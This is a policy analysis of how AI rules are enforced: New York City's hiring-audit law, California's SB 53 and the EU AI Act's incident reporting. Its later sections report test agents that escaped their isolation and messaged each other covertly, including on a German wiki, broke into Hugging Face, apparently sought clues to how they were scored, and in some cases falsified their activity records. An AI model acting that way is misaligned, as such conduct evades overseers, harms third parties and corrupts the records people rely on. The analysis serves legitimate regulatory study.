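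In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department received very few complaints in that time. The complaint system was part of the problem. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, and 75% of them never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

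The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. The staff did not prove any of these violations, and some companies may account for several. Still, the department missed most of them in what should have been its easiest cases. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had posted an audit, so the comparison does not cover employers that had not.

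The department had a manual for such reviews and could call on the city's technology office, but it used neither. Its commissioner at the time had told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She described its approach as "education-first".

In its reply to the Comptroller, the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more technical advice and checks that employers renew their audits each year. It declined to research why so few people complain, to set up ways of finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the possible violations the auditors had found. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance.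 The lack of evidence is a weak defence under this law, because widespread non-compliance would leave very little of it.

The department's enforcement powers are less clear. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's staff concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. If that power extends to Local Law 144, the department could make an employer explain how it weighs a tool's scores, and null compliance would be more of a problem for researchers and job seekers than for the city.

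The department became more aggressive in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. WilmerHale reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new data analysis division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes cases about matters such as delivery workers' pay and illegal job-placement fees, but none involving Local Law 144.

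The employers' duties had not changed by August 2026, when Cunningham and Witt described the same audit, publication and notice requirements. The City Council ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, in *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026). Connecticut drew on New York's framework for a law that takes effect in October 2027. That law requires notices but no audits, and it applies only where a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, so employers there will also have to judge whether the law covers them.

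### Making employers claim the exemption

If an employer uses software to score or rank candidates but considers itself exempt from the law, the city could require it to publish a signed statement. The statement would name the tool and its vendor, describe how recruiters use the output and explain why the law doesn't apply. Many of the 23 employers that told Consumer Reports they were not covered would have had to explain why. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, similarly required providers to register certain systems that they judged exempt.

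Some of those reasons would probably be wrong even as stated. Wright and colleagues found employers whose websites said they did not rely solely on such tools. That alone does not exempt an employer, because the law also applies if the tool's score outweighs every other factor. Other statements would be plausible but false, and a former recruiter or the vendor's records could contradict them. Similarly, it was easier to prove that Cruise's crash report was incomplete than to prove a design unsafe, because investigators had a written account to compare with the facts.

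The main weakness is that if an employer published nothing, it would still be unclear whether it had ignored the law or had no hiring software.

To use invented figures, if 10,000 employers each spent ten hours on a statement at $100 an hour, the total cost would be $10 million a year. Most of the expense would come from finding out how recruiters use the software, and employers would have to check again as their practices changed. Some would pay for an audit they did not need because they were afraid to sign the statement.

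### Making every employer file

Alternatively, the city could require every employer to file a short form each year stating whether it uses such a tool. In the Cornell study, 253 of the 267 employers with jobs in New York City had posted no audit. Under this rule, any of them that didn't file a form would have broken the law. The city could find the missing forms by comparing those it received with a list of employers from tax records. This check wouldn't require expertise in AI, which the department says it lacks.

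Employers could still falsely answer "no." The city could catch some of these false answers by picking forms at random and asking the employers who filed them for their software contracts.

The cost would fall mostly on employers with nothing to report. If 200,000 employers each spent half an hour on the form at $60 an hour, the total would be $6 million a year. If 10% of them forgot, the department would have to chase 20,000 employers. It cited limited resources when the Comptroller asked it to look for violations among far fewer. If only employers with at least 100 staff had to file, and there were 5,000 of them, filing would cost $150,000 a year and the department would have 500 to chase. But a small company's silence would be as hard to interpret as before.

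The two repairs work better together. Larger employers could declare on one form whether they use no tool, an exempt tool or a covered tool. Only those claiming an exemption would have to give reasons, and those with a covered tool would attach the audit. The city would then have the central collection of audits that both research teams recommended. Wright and colleagues would also extend the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer uses it. This would remove most disputes about exemptions but require more audits, including some of tools that barely affect who gets hired.

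An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 might still prefer to declare that it uses no tool. A discrimination suit could cost it far more than $547,500, so the penalty for a false declaration would have to be much higher than the current fines to deter this.

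## California's frontier AI law and the Hugging Face breach

California requires AI developers to report only accidents that meet a narrow definition, and it leaves them to decide which ones do, much as New York City leaves each employer to decide whether the city's law covers its hiring software. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using websites.) The break-in made headlines, but a state official told legislators that OpenAI had no duty to report it.

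California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety plan, follow it, and report the worst incidents to the state, but they don't need permission to train or release a model.

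### A plan that the developer has to follow

The safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework, describes how the developer manages catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which contains the statute's text, defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

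The framework has to explain how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what it does next, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The developer chooses the answers, but once it has published them, failing to follow them is a violation. The state can therefore prove a violation by comparing the framework with what the developer did, without having to prove that a release was dangerous. The developer supplies some of the evidence, because with each new model it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of the other steps it took under the framework.

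A developer may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may black out trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full text for five years. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, unless it makes them reasonably and in good faith.

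This arrangement gives companies a reason to write vague plans. A company that promises to run a particular test before every release can be caught skipping it, but it can nearly always claim to have kept a promise of "appropriate safeguards."

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring extra safeguards against any model with that rating deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities. It cited OpenAI's release documents, which showed that the company had not applied those safeguards.

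OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. In its view, the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

The complaint had no direct legal effect because only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty that SB 53 sets for violating a framework. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no court has ruled on which reading is right.

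An outside group with no access to OpenAI's systems found a possible violation within days, using two public documents. That is much more than a job seeker in New York can do with an employer's website. But the argument soon moved to a question outsiders could not settle, because OpenAI held most of the evidence about the model's autonomy. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by clarifying the framework before the release and publishing its reasons.

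### Reports to the state

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES needs to include only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to, whereas a carmaker must update NHTSA when it learns something materially new about a serious crash.

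Members of the public can also file reports through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Officials must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Large developers use the same portal to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets.

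The public cannot obtain these reports under California's open-records law. Cal OES and the Attorney General may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to security and trade secrets. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary that does not name companies.

Confidentiality makes it easier for a company to be candid, but it also produces null compliance. If a company has an accident and no report is public, outsiders can't tell whether it filed one in confidence, decided that the accident didn't qualify, or ignored the law. Legislators have the same difficulty. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news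 site.

Employees are the main check on a company that stays silent. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let them raise such concerns anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates, and share the concerns with directors every quarter. An employee who sues over retaliation only has to show that speaking up probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway.

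These whistleblower protections have the same high threshold as the rest of the law. If an accident doesn't count as a critical safety incident, the company doesn't violate the law by staying silent about it, so an employee who reports it must show a danger of catastrophe to be protected. A general California whistleblower statute also protects other employees, but only when they report violations.

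The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Frontier developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires reports within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. Both laws are stricter than California's in some respects, but Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three define a critical safety incident identically. A shorter deadline therefore doesn't affect events outside that definition.

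### The breach and who discovered it

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of their hacking skills, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it applies to its public products. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 joined the attack, apparently looking for clues about how the test was scored.

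The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage that agents caused, and soon resumes testing |
| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
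| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects them to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and discloses its role |

Hugging Face found the intrusion through its own monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by an autonomous system on a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know whose model was responsible. It could have reported the attack to Cal OES as a member of the public, but without being able to name the developer.

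Evidence outside the company therefore mattered here, as it did for Cruise. OpenAI could not have kept the break-in secret, because the victim had its own logs and had already published an account, though OpenAI might have hidden its own role for longer. Other events have lacked such an outside account. According to Mission Local, OpenAI's agents reportedly hijacked a German website in May, and the incident became public only when Reuters reported it in September.

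The late-May observation also raises the question of when a reporting deadline should start. SB 53 allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, and OpenAI says that the managers who handled the July outage did not know what the other team had seen. If the breach had been reportable and counted as discovered on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August. If noticing forbidden internet access in late May had triggered a duty to report, OpenAI would have had to tell the state by mid-June, nearly a month before the attack.

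### Why OpenAI may not have had to report it

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and Arnold and Llerena tested the breach against each of them in July.

**Stolen or altered weights.** This applies only if someone accessed, changed or took a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury resulted. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach, so it does not apply.

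The agents' behaviour fits the definition of a catastrophic risk quite well, since they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the harm was far below 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

**Loss of control.** OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but the law requires a report only if this causes death or bodily injury.

The deception category applies only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must do this outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. No injury is required.

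Arnold and Llerena doubted that the breach met all the conditions for deception. When they wrote, little was known about whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, and the agents may simply have been using every available means to solve the task. The evidence of deception grew stronger in August, when outside investigators found that some agents had falsified parts of their activity records.

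The law's condition about evaluations can be read in two ways. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled environment, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, because the legislature would not have needed to specify what an evaluation was designed to elicit if the exclusion covered every evaluation.

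Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. Arnold and Llerena note that the financial harm was limited and that the breach fell far short of mass injury or destruction. A prosecutor could quote OpenAI's own later description of the incident as a "warning shot" and as evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. But it is still not obvious that a break-in at one company shows a materially higher risk of a disaster a thousand times larger.

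The state took the narrow view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the 10 August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Snow spoke sixteen days before the investigators published their findings about falsified records, so the state reached its view without some of the best evidence against it.

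Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a developer has to know whether an event involved deception or raised the risk of catastrophe before it knows whether to report it, although the purpose of reporting is to find that out. The definition also makes failures to report hard to punish. A company could stay quiet about a similar event and later argue that it had reasonably judged one of the conditions unmet. SB 53 does not require the company to record that judgement at the time.

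A violation might be easier to prove from the framework in this case. The framework has to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. If OpenAI promised a form of monitoring in its published framework and didn't carry it out during the tests, that could be a violation even though nobody was hurt and no incident report was due.

### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

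Most of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from OpenAI and from three researchers it invited in. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and the researchers published a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two of the researchers worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third came from Redwood Research, a similar organisation.

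Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI, as they explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had planned on two days but invited them back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

OpenAI also set the investigation's scope. It covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The researchers did not examine how OpenAI had run its internal investigation or what it planned to fix, and Mission Local adds that they agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. They could therefore explain what the agents did, but could not determine whether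 OpenAI should have stopped them, which a court would most want to know.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the researchers' report, but the researchers say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. This worry affected some of their decisions during drafting and editing, though they stand by their findings.

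METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. That amount, for computing alone, is two-fifths of the largest fine that SB 53 allows for a violation. The three researchers could not read a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

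California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August. At the end of September, his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, an order to hand over information, and announced it in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

The civil lawsuit relies on two older laws, one on unfair competition (Business and Professions Code, section 17200) and one on public nuisance (Civil Code, section 3494). The front page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists both but not SB 53. The choice makes sense if the aim is to change how OpenAI works, because the older laws let a judge order a company to stop a practice, while SB 53 provides for fines. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the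 Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

Bonta mainly alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety. He claims that the company promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, broke its own internal policies, and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Like the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, this case compares a company's promises with its conduct, but Bonta can use any misleading public statement, not only those about catastrophic risk or the framework.

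The complaint also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is accurate, the public had heard about only a small share of these incidents. They still may not show that OpenAI violated SB 53, because most or all of them could fall below the threshold for the same reasons the Hugging Face attack did.

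Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. According to the complaint, the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If he is right, the case shows how enforcement can fail at the third step between breach and penalty, when records have to reach someone outside the company. Even if OpenAI had owed an incident report, it would not have helped much, because a date and a short description cannot replace the files.

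The two sides also seem to disagree about how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI has itself said that it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In the account OpenAI published in August, its own security alert came first, and it then notified Hugging Face. The internal records should be able to settle this.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General, and would continue to do so. In the remarks Boone quotes, he did not address the figure of 80. The court has not ruled on any allegations.

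Pusateri's complaint about being singled out has some merit. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own agents, and companies that disclosed nothing have attracted less attention. A rival could conclude from the lawsuit that it is safer not to disclose such incidents.

### Which events should companies report?

The research organisation GovAI made seven recommendations in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September. They would extend mandatory reporting to near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Researchers already tend to define incidents this way. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), for example, counts near misses as well as harmful events.

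California's SB 53 already covers incidents inside a company, and the company must state in its report whether internal use was involved. OpenAI would have had no duty to report the breach even if it had been selling the same agents to the public, because nobody was injured. Requiring companies to report near misses would therefore be a more important change than expanding the coverage of internal use.

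The risk of over-reporting is a serious objection. An agent that looks up a test answer online has misbehaved, and large developers probably see this constantly. If each case needed a report, officials would receive more than they could handle, and engineers would spend their time on forms. Companies might also test their models less, since every problem they found would create paperwork. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar effect when a duty depends on what a risk assessment finds and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment.

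The number of officials needed to review incident reports depends on which incidents the law covers. In May 2026 METR published a review of internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that documented 44 incidents of deliberate misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If five developers each had 80 losses of control a year, and each report took an official a full day to review, the work would take 400 working days, or about two full-time staff. If the law also covered minor cheating and each developer had 20,000 cases a year, it would take more than 400 staff.

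Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on whether information is likely to change the public's understanding of the risks, for example because it is unexpected or reveals a security failure. This sensibly describes what the state wants to know, but it would be hard to enforce because a company that said nothing could reply that it had not found the event surprising. A duty that applies whenever a model enters a computer system without the owner's permission would miss some interesting events, but a regulator could prove a violation from the victim's logs. Lesser events could go into a periodic summary, which Arnold and Llerena also suggest. For urgent cases, they propose a simple notice first and a full report once the company has dealt with the problem.

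The law could also require a developer that decides a serious event isn't reportable to record its reasons and keep them. This would take a lawyer an hour or two and give investigators something to check, much like a signed exemption for New York employers.

### Preserving the evidence and protecting those who report

GovAI also recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve. SB 53 requires them to keep the full versions of documents they publish in redacted form, but has no such rule for incident logs. By 4 August, fifteen state attorneys general led by Iowa's had directed OpenAI by letter to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Officials can send such a letter only after somebody has disclosed an event, and it cannot recover what a company has already deleted. Storing logs costs money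 and creates a target for thieves, but these drawbacks seem modest for a limited set of high-risk tests. A related recommendation is to make the attribution of agents more reliable, which would have let Hugging Face identify whose model had attacked it.

Safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly, are harder to judge. Suppose an accident has a 20% chance of becoming public if the company stays silent and a 40% chance if it files a report, because reports can leak or lead to investigations. If publicity costs the company $5 million, reporting costs it $2 million on average. If it stays silent and the accident becomes public, it also pays the maximum fine of $1 million. Silence therefore costs it 20% of $6 million, or $1.2 million, on average, so the company will stay silent.

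With these invented figures, the state could change the company's decision by raising the fine above $5 million, or by protecting companies that report so that publicity costs them less than $3 million. Immunity from SB 53's fines would achieve little, because the company in the example expects most of its losses to come from lawsuits and lost business. Immunity from all lawsuits would achieve more, but it would leave victims such as Hugging Face without compensation and remove much of the reason to be careful. A narrower protection could keep the report out of court while leaving the logs available as evidence, and could lapse if the company left out something important. GovAI recommends a pilot, which is reasonable because little is known about what would persuade AI companies to report.

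GovAI would also require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The Hugging Face case is good evidence for this, because outside researchers learned a lot in six days and could have learned more without OpenAI's limits. It also shows that such investigations have to be rare, because at $400,000 each for computing alone, 400 would cost $160 million, while five would cost $2 million. The investigators would need the power to see the company's internal communications as well as its agents' transcripts, and someone other than the company would have to choose their questions.

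### Attempts to change the law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had not supported until the governor signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the agents' attack on OpenAI's own research systems a few days later or the unauthorised messages in May, because neither had a third-party victim.

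The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to act on it. The gap apparently remained on November 10, when the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the things California needed to do. The report describes SB 53 as a first step that trusts companies to manage their own risks while giving officials the means to verify what they claim.

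Another California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify developers' safety practices before anything went wrong, and would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. In September 2026, GovAI found that existing rules did not reliably lead to independent investigations, and no certification system of this kind had made up for that. Certification could give outsiders regular access to a company's records, but the defence might protect a developer that passed its inspection and was careless afterwards.

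## The European duty to report serious incidents

OpenAI had no duty to tell California about the Hugging Face breach, but it did tell the European Union, whose AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents". About six weeks after OpenAI disclosed that breach, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German website in the spring. Whether OpenAI reported the takeover on time depends on when it found out, which the company has not said.

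### Two duties for two kinds of product

Article 55 of the Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, published by act legal, quotes the requirement that these providers "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents. They report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities.

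Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority. The European Commission's draft guidance on the article, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), says these reports should reveal dangerous patterns early and let authorities correct them. The EU has since postponed its main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, so Article 73 has little to apply to yet. National governments are also behind. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for market surveillance, which was due in August 2025.

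One event can trigger both duties. If a hiring program built on a general-purpose model unlawfully rejected thousands of disabled applicants, the program's maker might have to report to a national authority, and the model's developer might have to report to the AI Office.

Latham & Watkins, a law firm, summarises the Act's definition of a serious incident. An AI system must malfunction or be involved in an incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

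- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Near misses are not on the list, and neither are cyberattacks, unless they lead to one of these results.

Article 55 does not set a reporting deadline in days. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) attributes limits of two and 15 days to it, but they come from Article 73 and from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary, and the Commission accepts it as a way for model developers to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta has not.

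| What happened | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or stolen weights | No separate limit | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

### What the AI Office asks for

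The Commission published a reporting template for general-purpose models in November 2025. According to act legal, a complete report has nine parts. The initial report contains seven of them: when the incident started and ended, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response, and what it recommends that the authorities do. The company can later add a root cause analysis and any related patterns it has noticed, which may include near misses. If the company doesn't yet know something, it has to say so in the report.

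Under the Code, the company then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must keep the documents for at least five years. The Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

This is much more than California requires, but none of the nine parts is the date on which the company discovered the incident. The incident's start and end dates can't replace it, because a company may discover an incident months after it ended.

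### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone could edit, largely dormant by 2026. OpenAI's agents had permission to read it but not to post. They posted anyway, using it as a message board to share answers to the tasks OpenAI had set them and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. Willison (2026) lists the main dates in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. The posts began on 24 May, and a human moderator noticed them on 2 June and started removing them as spam. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June and stopped on 22 June, apart from a burst on 1 and 2 July.

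The moderator saw the posts first, but a group of researchers, including Sydney Von Arx, who heads the nonprofit Nightingale, publicly connected them with OpenAI. The researchers found the site in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agents, and published their findings on 4 September. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link with OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from cloud servers that OpenAI sometimes uses.

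Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that, according to two people familiar with the matter, OpenAI officials had already learned of the incident "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that some OpenAI investigators had wanted a wider inquiry into such behaviour but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

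Someone at OpenAI may have known much earlier. Nolan reports that the agents stopped abruptly after visitors from web addresses tied to the company came to the site, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had noticed the agents and shut them down. If so, employees knew by 22 June. But Seetharaman and Satter describe repeated visits by OpenAI employees "after the episode", which would be weaker evidence of when the company first knew.

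OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. The company said it had not disclosed the takeover because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the episode to the AI Office. On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Nolan and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* both took this to mean a report about the wiki and noted that the Commission would not give the date. However, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki episode. Regnier may have been talking about the Hugging Face report, or Euractiv may have misunderstood the Commission. More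 outlets say the report was about the wiki, but they were mostly relaying the same remarks, so the larger number is weak evidence.

OpenAI has not explained which model the agents used or how many other sites they posted on. Satter and Seetharaman spoke to several investigators for *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, and all of them put the number of other sites above ten. Von Arx's group counted 23. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, said OpenAI had not contacted him.

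### When the clock starts

To prove that a company reported with "undue delay", the AI Office has to show when the company knew about the incident and that it had no good reason for the delay. The Code sets a deadline in days, which removes the dispute over reasons but not the one over the starting date, because the deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

Suppose that the wiki takeover was a serious incident with a 15-day limit, and that OpenAI's report reached the AI Office on 7 September, the day Regnier spoke.

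| Event that starts the clock | Date in 2026 | Report due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents begin posting on DseWiki | 24 May | 8 June | 91 days late |
| Agents stop, perhaps because OpenAI shut them down | 22 June | 7 July | 62 days late |
| Officials learn of it, if "weeks ago" means two weeks before the Reuters story | 21 August | 5 September | 2 days late |
| Researchers publish their findings | 4 September | 19 September | 12 days early |

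If Euractiv is right that there was no report by 18 September, OpenAI would still have had a day left under the last of these dates. If the takeover was a cyberattack, every deadline would fall ten days sooner. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the agents' attempts to tamper with the site amounted to attempted hacking, which OpenAI disputed.

An engineer who shuts down misbehaving agents may regard the shutdown as routine maintenance, and the company's lawyers may hear about it weeks later or never. If a company counts as "aware" only once its lawyers know, it gains time by passing bad news along slowly. The EU could avoid this by copying the US road-safety regulator's broad definition of notice for crash reports.

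An early start gives the companies that monitor their agents most closely the most deadlines to meet. The Code already eases this burden by accepting incomplete initial reports, and the AI Office could ask for only a few lines within the first days.

An easier fix is to make companies record, for each possible incident, when a system first raised an alert, when a person first looked at it and when a manager first heard of it. Article 55 already requires companies to "keep track of" and "document" serious incidents, so the AI Office could arguably demand these dates now, but an explicit rule would leave less room for dispute. A company could still falsify the dates. In the wiki case, the AI Office could check them against the website's records of who visited and when, but few incidents inside a company leave that kind of evidence elsewhere.

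### Whether the Act covers testing at all

OpenAI could also argue that it owed no report about the wiki. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models before they go on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) points out that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

Lawyers disagree about whether even the Hugging Face breach had to be reported. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the exemption probably covers it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. OpenAI said an unreleased internal model was chiefly responsible. But The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, was also involved, which may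 have made the exemption harder to claim.

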